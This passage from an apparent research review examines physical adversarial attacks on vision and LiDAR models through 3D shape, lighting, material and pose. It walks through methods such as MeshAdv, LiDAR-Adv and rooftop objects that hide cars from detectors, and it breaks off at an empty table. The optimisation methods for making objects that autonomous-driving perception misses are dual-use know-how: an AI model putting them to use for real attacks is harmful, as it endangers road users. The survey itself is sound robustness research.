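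Such renderers estimate their integrals from random rays, so their results are noisy. An estimate is unbiased if its average over many runs is the true value, so using enough rays can bring it as close to that value as needed. *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* (Zeng, Cai and Zhao, 2025) credits Tzu-Mao Li and colleagues (2018) with the first unbiased derivative of the rendering equation. Li's method, edge sampling, picks random points along the edges and measures the difference in light between the two sides. On a mesh with smooth shading, only the edges on an object's outline matter. For the camera's own view, the program can find the outline by projecting the mesh once. For bounced light, the outline depends on which surface point it is seen from, so the program has to search for it again at each bounce, which is slow in detailed scenes.

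Later methods cut this cost in two ways. Path-space methods start from an edge, draw a line that grazes it, and extend the line in both directions until it reaches a lamp and the camera, so no search is necessary. Reparameterisation moves the sampled rays along with the edge so that none of them crosses it. In the one-pixel example, let u run from 0 to 1 and write positions on the triangle's side as xu and those on the background's side as x + (1 − x)u. The pixel's brightness becomes

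I(x) = ∫ 0.9x du + ∫ 0.1(1 − x) du

Neither integral contains a jump, so ordinary differentiation gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In a real scene, the program has to compute how the edges move. The first version, by Guillaume Loubet and colleagues (2019), estimates the motion from a few extra rays and is biased. Sai Bangaru and colleagues removed the bias in 2020 by blending the motions of many nearby rays.

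The research renderer Mitsuba 2 uses Loubet's version. Users of its successor, Mitsuba 3, choose the method. The basic method computes only the interior term and is suitable for optimising textures, lights and materials. Optimising a shape requires a method that also handles boundaries.

Glossy materials can make gradients noisy even when the shape is fixed. Renderers send most rays towards the brightest part of a highlight because this reduces noise in the image. But the highlight's slope is zero at its peak and steepest on its sides, where few rays go, so the gradient is much noisier than the image. Zeng, Cai and Zhao describe a remedy that samples the two sides in matching pairs, so that their large positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

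Speed is the main obstacle to using these renderers for attacks that need thousands of random views. Laine and colleagues report that Li's renderer takes about 100 milliseconds per image for a simple scene at 640 × 480 pixels with light bounces turned off, and seconds or minutes with full light simulation.

### Leaving the edges out

Liu, Tao and colleagues built the renderer for *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* on the opposite principle, ignoring edges altogether. They assume matte surfaces, distant lights, one colour per triangle, and no shadows or bounces. They describe the lighting with spherical harmonics, smooth functions on the sphere that play the role of low and high notes in a sound. A pixel's value is then

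I = ρ · Σₖ Uₖ · Hₖ(n)

where ρ is the albedo, n is the direction the triangle faces, Uₖ is the strength of the k-th lighting pattern, and Hₖ(n) is the share of that pattern which the triangle receives. They use 49 patterns for each colour channel. The derivative with respect to Uₖ is just ρHₖ(n), and the derivative with respect to ρ is the sum.

Shape affects the shading only through n. If a triangle's corner, at height h from the opposite edge, moves a small distance δ out of the triangle's plane, the triangle tilts by about δ/h radians. Moving the corner of a 10 mm high triangle by 1 mm tilts it by nearly 6 degrees, which changes its brightness by about a tenth under a lamp at 45 degrees. Smaller triangles tilt more for the same movement, so tiny displacements can change the shading of a fine mesh a great deal.

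They justify leaving out the edges by arguing that visibility does not change under an infinitesimal movement. This holds for a renderer that tests pixel centres, since an edge almost never lies exactly on one, but not for a camera, whose pixels average over an area. For a camera, the boundary slope is 0.8 however small the movement is. Their optimiser can therefore find dents and bumps that alter the shading, but it gets no signal that a wider or narrower outline would help. In return, the method is fast, usually finding an adversarial object in a few seconds. It also handled more than 100,000 variables, while OpenDR ran out of memory above 3,500.

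### Learning to imitate a renderer

A neural network trained to turn a description of a scene into a picture provides gradients for everything in the description. Xiaohui Zeng and colleagues used such a network in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017) to alter surface directions, lighting and materials. Liu, Tao and colleagues object that the network reproduces the style of its training pictures, and report that attacks using it took 12 minutes each on average.

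A more basic problem is that a network can imitate the picture well and still have bad gradients. Suppose the true brightness of a pixel is f(x) and the network produces f(x) + 0.01 sin(100x). The two never differ by more than 0.01, which nobody would notice, but their slopes differ by up to 1. An optimiser moves towards inputs that change the vision model's output most, so it tends to exploit these ripples. The only safeguard is to render the finished object with a real renderer and test it again.

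### The renderers compared

In the table, "material" means properties other than albedo, such as gloss. The bias column concerns the gradient.

| Renderer | Texture | Shape | Light | Material | Cost | Bias | Attacks that used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDR | Vertex colours only | Yes | Yes | No | Heavy memory use | Yes, estimated from finished pixels | None identified |
| Neural 3D Mesh Renderer | Yes | Yes | Lamp and background light | No | Low on small meshes, scales poorly | At edges | Xiao and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; FCA |
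| Soft Rasterizer | Yes | Yes, including hidden triangles | Yes | Simple models | High on large meshes | None for its own blurred picture | None identified |
| PyTorch3D | Yes | Yes, nearest K triangles | Yes | If the user writes the model | Lower than Soft Rasterizer | As Soft Rasterizer, plus the cut-off at K | Meloni and colleagues |
| nvdiffrast | Yes, with mipmapping | Yes | Yes | If the user writes the model | Low, even at high resolution | Small, at edges | None identified |
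| Li and colleagues' edge sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes, with bounces | Yes | 0.1 seconds to minutes per picture | None, but noisy | None identified |
| Mitsuba 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes, with a suitable method | Yes, with bounces | Yes | Seconds to minutes with bounces | Depends on the method | None identified |
| Liu, Tao and colleagues' analytic renderer | One colour per triangle | Shading only | Yes, distant light | No | Seconds per attack | Omits edges | Liu, Tao and colleagues |
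| Learned network | Depends on training | Surface directions only, in Zeng's version | Yes | Yes | Training, then minutes per attack | Depends on training data | Xiaohui Zeng and colleagues |

The PyTorch3D entry refers to Enrico Meloni and colleagues (2021). According to *RenderBender*, they made adversarial objects with that library and tested them in other software. The survey also lists Xiaohui Zeng's attack as using PyTorch3D, which must be a mistake, since the attack appeared in 2017 and the library in 2020.

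### Is the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer physically based?

Xiao and colleagues describe the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer as physically based. Liu, Tao and colleagues call it approximate and reserve "physically based" for their own renderer. Both descriptions are partly right, because "physically based" refers to the picture and "approximate" refers mainly to the gradient.

The Neural 3D Mesh Renderer applies a physical law when it shades matte surfaces, but it leaves out gloss, shadows and bounced light, which "physically based" usually implies in computer graphics. When Xiao and colleagues wanted photorealistic pictures, they used an early version of Mitsuba instead. The renderer of Liu, Tao and colleagues leaves out the same effects, so the term fits it little better, although its 49 lighting patterns can represent the light from a real sky or room far better than a few lamps can.

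Liu, Tao and colleagues correctly say that the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer approximates the effect of moving an edge, though its derivatives for texture and light need no approximation. Their own renderer has exact shading derivatives but sets the edge term to zero, so neither renderer gives the full derivative for shape. Their comparison also calls the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer "unbiased", meaning only that it does not depend on training data, but its shape gradient is biased in the statistical sense.

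For an adversarial object, errors in the rendered image do more harm than errors in the gradient. A designer can check the finished object by rendering it and running the vision model, so a poor gradient may waste steps or miss a stronger attack, but it can't make a failed attack look successful. If the image is wrong, the attack may work only in that renderer. Xiao and colleagues raised this doubt about the custom renderer in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, but it also applied to their own work. Their targeted attacks barely carried over when they rendered the altered shapes in Mitsuba with the same camera and lights.

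### Which renderers are in use now?

Known attacks that used the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer date from 2018 to 2022. *RenderBender*, from 2025, names Mitsuba and PyTorch3D as examples of differentiable renderers and notes that such tools often lack the simulation features of game engines and driving simulators. Researchers therefore often pair them with software that doesn't compute gradients, such as Unreal Engine, Blender or the driving simulator CARLA. Some recent attacks replace the mesh with a neural radiance field or Gaussian splats, whose soft, semi-transparent contents mostly avoid the edge problem. There appears to be no published count of the renderers that attack papers used in 2026.

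## Can changing an object's shape alone fool a model?

Small changes to an object's shape can fool an image classifier almost every time if the camera and lights stay where they were during optimisation. These changes work much less well from other viewpoints. Shape matters more for laser scanners, which measure distance and hardly respond to colour. Most physical tests of adversarial shapes have used these scanners.

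### Dents in plain objects

In *MeshAdv*, Xiao and colleagues separated shape from texture by using 3D models with a single uniform colour. They rendered seven kinds of object, including aeroplanes, bicycles and chairs, each under 72 random combinations of camera and lighting settings. They used only combinations in which both of their classifiers, Inception v3 and DenseNet, labelled the unaltered object correctly. For each image, they then used gradient descent, which could move any vertex of the mesh, to try to make the classifier label the object as each of the other six kinds.

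The targeted attack succeeded every time against DenseNet and 99.8% of the time against Inception. Against Inception, even the hardest target label had a success rate of 98.6%. The optimiser moved vertices most where the surface curves sharply and is close to the camera, such as along edges. A small displacement there greatly changes the surface's angle, and so its shading.

People still recognised the objects. Across 3,820 trials, 49 participants saw a misclassified picture for two seconds and chose between the true label and the classifier's wrong one. They chose the true label 99.29% of the time, but they never had to compare an altered object with its original, so the study doesn't show that the dents went unnoticed.

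An altered object can also affect whether a model detects other objects nearby. Xiao and colleagues put a virtual rabbit on a desk in a simulated room and changed the rabbit's shape until the detector YOLOv3 no longer detected the desk. They also rendered altered objects into an outdoor photograph to make the detector miss a real dog and, separately, a real bicycle. Each test used a single scene and a fixed camera.

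### Keeping neighbouring vertices together

If every vertex could move freely, the surface would break up into spikes. Xiao and colleagues discourage this by adding a Laplacian penalty to the loss:

penalty = Σᵢ Σ_q ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖²

Here Δvᵢ is the distance and direction that vertex i has moved, and q runs over the vertices joined to vertex i by an edge. The penalty grows when a vertex moves differently from its neighbours.

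If the optimiser pushes only the middle of three vertices in a row outwards, by 1 mm, each of the two edges has a difference of 1. The formula counts each edge twice, so the penalty is 4. Its slope is 8 for the middle vertex and −4 for each of the others, so a gradient step of size 0.05 pulls the middle vertex back to 0.6 mm and pushes its neighbours out to 0.2 mm. The spike becomes a low bump, and the penalty falls to 0.64. The penalty would have been zero if all three vertices had moved by 1 mm, so it allows broad bulges of any height. The attack works against this smoothing, and the optimisation settles on a shape that balances the two.

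### Other viewpoints

Xiao and colleagues next optimised a single shape over 5, 10 or 15 camera angles and tested it on 20 new angles from the same range. The table shows the share of new angles at which the classifier chose the target label.

| Views used to optimise | Camera angles 45° to 60° | 35° to 70° | 15° to 75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

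More training views helped in every column. But in the narrowest range, 15 views lie only about a degree apart on average, and the shape still failed in a fifth of the new views. This suggests that gaps between the training views are only part of the problem, and that it's also hard to fool the model from many views at once with one smooth, subtly altered shape.

Liu and colleagues obtained far lower rates in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*. Their renderer, which ignores edges, changes a shape only through the directions its triangles face. For a triangle with unit normal n and a corner v, the derivative is

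∂n/∂v = h nᵀ / ‖h‖²

where h is the shortest vector from the corner to the opposite edge. (The paper defines h as pointing the other way, which would require a minus sign.) The factor nᵀ picks out the part of the corner's movement that is perpendicular to the triangle. Sliding the corner within the triangle's own plane has no effect on the normal, so the optimiser gets no signal to do it. To give the optimiser more points to move, Liu and colleagues split their meshes until they had more than 10,000 vertices.

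In one study, changing only an object's shape fooled the classifier ResNet into seeing a rifle or a slug from a single view. ResNet also labelled an altered jaguar a cat from one side and a dog from the other. Moving surface points at random, within the same limit on displacement, fooled it less often than optimising the shape. A further test used 500 views that ResNet had originally classified correctly. A shape optimised on one of these views fooled ResNet in 0.6% of the others, and a shape optimised on five did so in 3.6%. Optimising the lighting instead of the shape raised these rates to 29.4% and 64.2%.

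Part of the reason is that the gradient reaches only the faces the camera can see. After optimisation on one view, the far side of the object still has its original shape, whereas a change in the lighting affects every side. Paint has the same limitation, but it keeps its colour when the object turns, while the brightness of a dent changes. Suppose a lamp shines on a surface at 45 degrees and a dent tilts part of the surface 6 degrees towards the lamp. That part becomes about 10% brighter than its surroundings. If the object turns so that the light comes from the opposite side, the same part becomes 11% darker than its surroundings, whereas a patch of lighter paint would still be lighter.

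Paint can also make a surface nearly black or nearly white and change its hue, while a gentle tilt changes the brightness only a little. Neither group tested these explanations separately. The comparison with the 3D-printed turtle is also uneven, because Athalye and colleagues sampled at least eight new poses at every step, far more in total than the 15 views in *MeshAdv*.

### The same shapes in another renderer

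To see how much the attack depended on their simple renderer, Xiao and colleagues rendered the finished shapes in Mitsuba, which adds shadows and bounced light, with the same camera and lights. DenseNet misclassified 59.8% of the images and Inception 60.9%. For Inception, the rate ranged from 32% for shapes designed to be classified as chairs to 83% for those designed to be classified as bicycles. The dents still caused errors, but the classifiers rarely gave the chosen wrong label. Xiao and colleagues had screened the unaltered objects only in the simple renderer, so some of the errors may have come from the change of renderer alone.

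They also considered an attacker who has a picture of the object, its 3D model and its outline in the picture, but doesn't know the camera position or the lighting. The attacker first finds the camera P that minimises

‖R_mask(S; P) − M‖²

where M is the object's silhouette in the picture and R_mask is the silhouette that the differentiable renderer draws. A silhouette has no shading, so this step works without knowing the lights, but it needs a renderer with gradients for edges. With the camera fixed, the attacker adjusts five lamps and a uniform background light until the rendered object matches the picture inside the silhouette. The attacker then optimises the shape under these estimates, adding small random errors to the camera and lights so that the result doesn't depend on exact values.

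In the original Mitsuba scenes, an airliner altered this way was classified as a "hammerhead" (the shark), and an altered rabbit made YOLOv3 miss a chair. The procedure can therefore produce targeted attacks that still work in a different renderer, but two examples are too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

### Shapes for laser scanners

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) scanner sends out laser pulses at fixed angles and times their return. This gives a point cloud, the set of 3D positions where pulses hit something. A painted pattern barely affects the timing, so an attacker has to change the shape. The scanner also records the strength of each returning pulse, which depends on the material.

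Rendering a point cloud means finding where each laser beam first meets the mesh. That point's position is differentiable as long as the beam stays on the same triangle. If a panel facing the scanner moves 2 cm closer, its points also move 2 cm closer. If the panel is slanted by 60 degrees, moving it 2 cm outwards along its normal moves each point 4 cm along its beam. However, the points are sparse. The 64-beam scanner in most of these studies has about 0.4 degrees between rows, or 14 cm at 20 metres, so only three or four rows hit a 50 cm box at that distance.

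In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) describe LiDAR-Adv as the first attack of this kind. It targets Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform. Apollo divides the ground into cells and gives its neural network a summary of each cell, such as the number of LiDAR points in it and their greatest height. The count changes only when a point crosses a cell border, and then by a whole unit, so it provides no useful gradient.

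Cao and colleagues replaced the hard count, which assigns each point to a single cell, with a soft count that shares each point among nearby cells. In one dimension, with cell centres at 0 and 1, the hard count assigns a point at 0.3 entirely to the first cell. The soft count gives 0.7 of it to the first cell and 0.3 to the second, and if the point moves to 0.4, the shares become 0.6 and 0.4. The soft count has a good slope, but its values differ from the hard count's 1 and 0, so an object that fools the softened system may not fool Apollo. A steep S-shaped curve corrects the values at 0.3 to about 0.9997 and 0.0003, but reduces the slope there from 1 to roughly 0.01. The final version blends the two curves.

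LiDAR-Adv hid cube-like objects 50 cm wide from Apollo at 32 of 45 combinations of position and angle (71%). For objects 75 cm wide, which catch more laser pulses, it succeeded at 23 of 45 (51%). An evolutionary search without gradients succeeded in 62% and 36% of cases, respectively, and produced rougher shapes. With a different loss, LiDAR-Adv could also change Apollo's label for an object, for example to "pedestrian". This worked in 75% of cases across four starting shapes.

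For a physical test, the researchers 3D-printed one object at full size, placed it on a road and drove past it in a car fitted with a scanner. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames and missed a plain box of the same size in 6 of 18. The difference is large, but frames from the same drive resemble each other, so the 36 frames are weaker evidence than 36 separate trials would be.

### Cargo that hides a car

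In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) placed a mesh on car roofs to try to hide the cars from a detector. They used cars from KITTI, a public collection of recorded street scenes, and optimised one shape to work on any car. The mesh began as a flattened sphere about 1.4 metres across and 1 metre high. An attack counted as a success if the detector found the car with an IoU above 0.7, as seen from overhead, before the mesh was added but not afterwards.

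Tu et al.'s smoothness penalty compares each vertex's position with the average position of its neighbours, so it penalises roughness in the finished object, while *MeshAdv* penalises roughness in how the vertices were moved. Tu et al.'s penalty would be above zero for a box with sharp corners even if no vertex had moved.

The success rate depended heavily on the detector. It was 77.3% for PIXOR, which divides space into a 3D grid and records the cells that contain points, and 57.5% for PointPillar, which groups points into vertical columns. It was only 32.3% for PointRCNN, which works on the raw points, and close to zero for cars near the scanner. Tu and colleagues suspect this is because PointRCNN proposes a box from every point, and a nearby car has too many points to suppress. PIXOR became much harder to fool when they gave it the column-based input without changing the rest of the network.

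They also altered ordinary objects that people might carry on a vehicle's roof, moving each vertex by no more than 3 cm. The table gives success rates against PIXOR.

| Object on the roof | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

An unaltered canoe hid more than a quarter of the cars. Cars with luggage on the roof were presumably rare in the training data, so part of the effect comes from unfamiliarity rather than the attack. All these results are simulated, and Tu and colleagues report no printed object. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021), from Tu's group, uses a rooftop object to attack a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data. The attack also produced false detections far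 from the car, partly because the detector matched pixels to the wrong laser points.

### Fooling a camera and a scanner together

Many self-driving systems combine cameras with LiDAR, partly on the assumption that an attacker can't fool both at once. Changing an object's shape affects both sensors. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, rendered the same mesh for each sensor, using the known offset between the sensors to keep the views consistent. The optimiser then lowered the sum of the two detectors' confidence scores.

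The researchers tested a traffic cone 1 metre high, a bench and a child's toy car, each in 100 KITTI scenes where the detectors always found the unaltered object. The object stood 7 metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. An attack succeeded only if the camera model and the LiDAR model both missed the object. Attacks succeeded in 100% of scenes for the cone and the bench, and in 91% to 97% for the toy car, depending on the models.

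Each vertex could move up to 2 cm along each axis, or up to 3.46 cm in total. The cone's vertices moved about 3.3 cm on average, so almost all of them moved nearly as far as they could. With a limit of 0.5 cm per axis, the success rate fell to 76%. Random dents with about the same average size as the 2 cm attack's changes worked in only 8% of scenes, which is good evidence that the optimisation, not just the damage, hid the cone.

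The optimised object must also be possible to manufacture. A 3D printer needs a closed surface without degenerate triangles, as *RenderBender* points out. *MeshAdv* did not test whether its objects could be made, but Cao's group checked their meshes with commercial software and found that all were printable.

Their physical tests were more limited than the simulations. Early in the project, they drove a vehicle with a full-size scanner around a 3D-printed 75 cm cube. An older version of Apollo's LiDAR model detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box. They then lost access to the vehicle, so they used a phone camera and a smaller scanner to test cones about 15 cm high on a miniature road made of printed paper. Software enlarged the point clouds to full scale. The detectors found the ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions, and both missed the adversarial one at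 18.

All 20 positions lay within a 6 cm square, at a distance equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road. This is closer than the 7 metres at which a car travelling at 25 miles per hour would need to brake. The researchers chose this area because the detectors found the ordinary cone most reliably there. That makes the comparison fair, but they did not test other distances or print a full-size cone.

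### Would a plain sphere do as well?

In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the rooftop attack on five detectors and added an unoptimised sphere as a control. They defined success as the relative fall in average precision at an IoU of 0.7, so a drop from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. This isn't the share of cars hidden, and the numbers can't be compared directly with Tu's. The table gives KITTI results for 3D boxes.

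| Detector | Plain sphere | Tu's method | Cheng's better variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 26.3% | 36.3% | 44.3% |
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 22.4% | 37.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 7.0% | 32.0% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 21.5% | 29.8% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 12.7% | 17.5% |

The plain sphere alone did more than half as much damage as the best attack on three of the five detectors. Against PV-RCNN, it did three times as much damage as the shape from Tu's method. Tu and colleagues had reported that their starting sphere made little difference to detection. The two findings may be compatible, because Tu and colleagues scored boxes only from overhead. The detectors lost between 1% and 10% of their precision to Cheng and colleagues' sphere when scored that way. Scoring in 3D also requires a box to have the right height, which an object on the roof probably disturbs most.

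Tests of the shapes designed on KITTI further weakened the case for optimisation when they used scans from the driving simulator CARLA. The plain sphere did about as well as the optimised shapes against PV-RCNN, Voxel R-CNN and SECOND. The optimised shape did better against PointRCNN, raising the loss of precision from 48% to 62%.

Optimising the shape made a clearer difference in simulated driving scenes. When a car cut in front of the scanner, PointPillar's average precision was 0.61 with nothing on the car's roof, 0.58 with a sphere, 0.55 with the shape from Tu's method and 0.33 with the best shape from Cheng's. With simulated sensor noise, the sphere alone lowered average precision from 0.73 to 0.41, and the best shape lowered it to 0.17.

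Tu's and Cheng's experiments both left out the strength of the returning pulses, which Cheng and colleagues set to zero. A real detector may use that information, and a printed plastic object may reflect differently from a car. Cheng and colleagues printed one object and put it on a small car in front of a real scanner, but they give no detection rates. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, lists AE-Morpher, a 2024 method intended to make such objects work more reliably in physical use.

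## Can lighting, material or pose fool a model?

Changing only the lighting or only the pose can fool an image classifier. Changing only the material has worked much less often, though few researchers have tried it. Turning an object at random was usually enough to fool the classifiers of 2018, so it is hard to tell how much optimising the pose adds.

### Bounding the physical change

Pixel attacks change each colour value by at most ε. This limit is written ‖ΔI‖∞ ≤ ε, where ΔI is the change to the image and ‖·‖∞ is the size of the largest single change. The images that satisfy it form a norm-ball around the original. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu and colleagues limit changes to the scene instead. For lighting described by a list of numbers U, the limit is ‖ΔU‖∞ ≤ δ, and the pixels may change as much as the new light makes them. They call the set of allowed changes a parametric norm-ball.

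They argue that relighting a scene permits large pixel changes that still look natural. Switching off a lamp alters almost every pixel in a photograph, yet the photograph remains believable. In their examples, relit images differ from the originals by up to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas many pixel attacks limit changes to ε = 16/255, or about 0.06.

Lighting attacks need larger pixel changes because a light changes many pixels together. Suppose four pixels have loss slopes of 2, −3, 1 and −1. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction helps lowers the loss by 0.07. A lamp that brightens all four equally has a combined slope of −1, so brightening them by 0.01 lowers the loss by only 0.01. To match the pixel attack, the lamp must brighten every pixel by 0.07, seven times as much.

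A parametric limit has its own weakness. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) points out that physical parameters come in different units. Liu and colleagues allowed each lighting coefficient to change by 0.1 and each surface point to move by 0.002 along each axis. The sizes of these two changes can't be compared, so their success rates for light and shape don't show which is easier to attack.

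### Adversarial lighting

The 49 spherical-harmonic lighting patterns that Liu and colleagues use for each colour channel fall into seven bands. Band 0 is uniform light, and each later band varies more finely with direction. Band l contains 2l + 1 patterns, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 + 11 + 13 = 49. The optimiser adjusts the patterns' strengths, or coefficients, by repeating the update

U ← U − γ · Σ (∂C/∂I) · (∂I/∂U), summed over all camera views

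where C is a cost that falls as the classifier errs and γ is the step size. It usually needs fewer than ten steps.

The 49 coefficients are too few to describe a narrow spotlight or fine stripes, because even band 6 has features roughly 30 degrees across. Matte surfaces blur the light further. For these surfaces, the paper's shading formula multiplies band 0 by π, band 2 by π/4, band 6 by π/64, and bands 3 and 5 by zero, so 18 of the coefficients have no effect on the object's appearance. The optimiser can still produce strange lighting, such as green on one side and magenta on the other, because each colour channel has its own coefficients.

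In one example, the classifier ResNet-101 labelled a relit T-shirt "miniskirt" with 28% confidence, ahead of "T-shirt" at 21%. Liu and colleagues also tested their lights on unseen views, where the success rate was 29.4% after optimising on one view and 64.2% after five. They included no random light for comparison in this test, so unfamiliar lighting alone may account for some of the errors. A separate test included random changes of the same size, which fooled the classifier less often than optimised ones.

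For outdoor scenes, Liu and colleagues restricted the light to what a standard skylight model can produce. It has three parameters: the sun's height, its compass direction and the haziness of the air. Each of the 49 coefficients is a smooth function of these three, so one more application of the chain rule gives, for the sun's height θ,

∂C/∂θ = Σₖ (∂C/∂Uₖ) · (∂Uₖ/∂θ)

They still found skies that fooled the classifier, but with only three parameters to adjust, such skies were harder to find.

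### Lighting and material under a pixel limit

Zeng and colleagues changed physical parameters while keeping the pixel limit. Their differentiable renderer, the learned network described earlier, takes surface normals (the direction the surface faces at each pixel), a map of the surrounding light, and a BRDF for the material. They attacked two classifiers on 233 rendered images that both had labelled correctly, and limited the change in each colour value to 18 out of 255. They also attacked IEP, a system that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as their number or colour. Any wrong label or answer counted as a success.

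| What changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 | Pixel change, ResNet-34 | IEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels directly | 100% | 99.6% | 0.005 | 96.3% |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 88.4% | 0.009 | 83.7% |
| Illumination | 29.6% | 14.2% | 0.029 | 48.7% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% | 0.055 | 8.3% |
| All three physical properties | 94.4% | 94.9% | 0.016 | 90.7% |

Material changes fooled ResNet-34 on only 8 of the 233 images, and those needed about ten times the pixel change of a direct attack, measured as a root-mean-square value on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of pixels that each parameter affects. A surface normal affects one small spot, while a lighting or material parameter affects much of the picture.

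Changing normals is therefore close to editing pixels, and it accounts for most of the combined success. It is also the least physical of the three changes. Xiao and colleagues object that normals adjusted from one fixed camera may not correspond to any plausible shape. The illumination and material rows are better evidence about physical changes, and most of those attacks on the classifiers failed. These failures don't contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, who let the pixels change far more.

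Zeng and colleagues then switched to Blender, a more realistic renderer that doesn't provide gradients, so they estimated the gradients by changing each parameter slightly. To attack the classifiers, they adjusted 14 parameters, five for the lights and three each for the object's rotation, position and colour. The attack penalised pixel changes instead of capping them. It fooled AlexNet on 14 of 102 images and ResNet-34 on 6, while direct pixel attacks succeeded on 99 and 102. Against IEP, it succeeded on 22 of 100 targets, compared with 66 for pixel attacks given the same number of steps.

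The Blender attack had far fewer parameters and could not adjust individual normals, so the drop from the first renderer to the second doesn't measure the value of gradients. Changes sometimes had more effect in combination. In one image, rotating the object had little effect by itself but greatly strengthened an attack on its colour.

### Unusual poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed only the position and rotation of each object, keeping its shape, texture and lighting fixed. They used 30 detailed 3D models, 20 of vehicles and the rest of street items such as traffic lights. Inception-v3 labelled 83% of ordinary upright views correctly. When they placed the objects at random positions and angles, the median object was labelled correctly in only 3.09% of images. The often-repeated claim that the network errs on 97% of the pose space comes from this result.

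The 97% error rate is for random poses, chosen without optimisation. It is a poor guide to how often the network would err on a road, where buses are usually upright. Distance also contributed to the errors, since some of the random positions were so far away that the object looked small. The network's correct answers were mostly for objects near the camera.

Small movements could also cause errors. Alcorn and colleagues started from correctly labelled poses, and the smallest rotation they found that changed the label was typically 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis. A sideways shift of two pixels could be enough. The starting poses were random, so many were probably already close to failure.

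To test optimised attacks, the researchers targeted the 50 wrong labels that random poses had most often produced for each object. Random search reached the target label in 78% of trials. Gradient descent reached it in 92% when they estimated the gradients by making small changes and re-rendering, a gain of 14 percentage points on these fairly easy targets. With gradients from the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, the success rate was only 32%, but the set-up differed, so this result is not directly comparable.

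That renderer only approximates the effect of moving an edge, and a change of pose moves every edge of the object. Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients surprisingly noisy. A differentiable renderer is also hardly necessary for pose. Six numbers describe a pose, or nine in their encoding of the angles, so estimating the gradient takes 18 renders, compared with tens of thousands for the vertices of a mesh. Their ordinary renderer was also several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one.

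The high baseline error also weakens the evidence that adversarial poses transfer between models. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence, but it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. The poses chosen to fool Inception-v3 were therefore barely harder for AlexNet than random ones.

Newer models handle unusual poses much better. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* that EfficientNet, a strong image classifier, failed on 14.5% of random poses. They then tested other models on rotated objects, about half of them chosen because EfficientNet got them wrong. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), was right 97.7% of the time, close to the human 98.9%. The best of five pure vision networks managed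 70.1%. Each question offered only two labels, so guessing would score 50%, and these figures can't be compared with Inception's 3.09% on a list of 1,000 labels. They do show that models need not fail on rotated objects, although GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did clearly worse on them than on upright ones.

Networks also make errors on camera positions and lighting within the range they were trained on, so unfamiliar views don't explain every failure. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained networks on half a million renderings with cameras and lights drawn evenly from a fixed range. Starting from images the networks labelled correctly, an evolutionary search over camera positions found errors within that range in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83%. A search over lighting found errors in 42% of cases, with an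 average change of 6.52%. However, the networks were only 58% to 82% accurate on new random images, so a correctly labelled image was seldom far from a mislabelled one.

### Who controls the light?

Xiao and colleagues object that changing the light is "less realistic in open environments" than changing an object, and that people can see the change. They are right about daylight, because a lamp or projector has to be bright enough to show up against the sun. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) note in *When Lighting Deceives* that bright surroundings overwhelm many optical attacks.

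An attacker indoors can try to fool a model by shining a light on an object. In *Projecting Trouble* (2018), a projector shone an optimised pattern on a toy car, and the classifier's output changed from 89% "automobile" to 57% "truck". The demonstration was fragile, because changing the car's distance or angle altered the output considerably even without the projector. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), Zhao, Hu and colleagues used a torch to cast a coloured triangle on household objects, which caused several vision-language models to misidentify them.

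The other reply to the objection is that these tests measure robustness even when no one is attacking. The sun's position changes naturally, and a developer needs to know which positions cause errors. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) jointly optimised 2,256 parameters of a stop-sign scene, including the sun's position, the camera and the sign's shape, until a classifier's scores for "street sign" and "traffic light" fell. No attacker could arrange such a scene, but the work proposes using such cases as training data. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on adversarially lit renderings, which improved its accuracy on real photographs.

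For a robustness test, the error rate under random light matters as much as the worst case. Liu, Ruan and colleagues measured both on 300 photographs. They used an image-generating model to relight each photograph as if three lamps had been added, and a gradient-free search to find the worst lamp settings. Zhao and colleagues later used the same photographs for a digital version of their triangle. The table gives the accuracy of four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels.

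| Model | Original | Random relighting | Optimised relighting | Optimised triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
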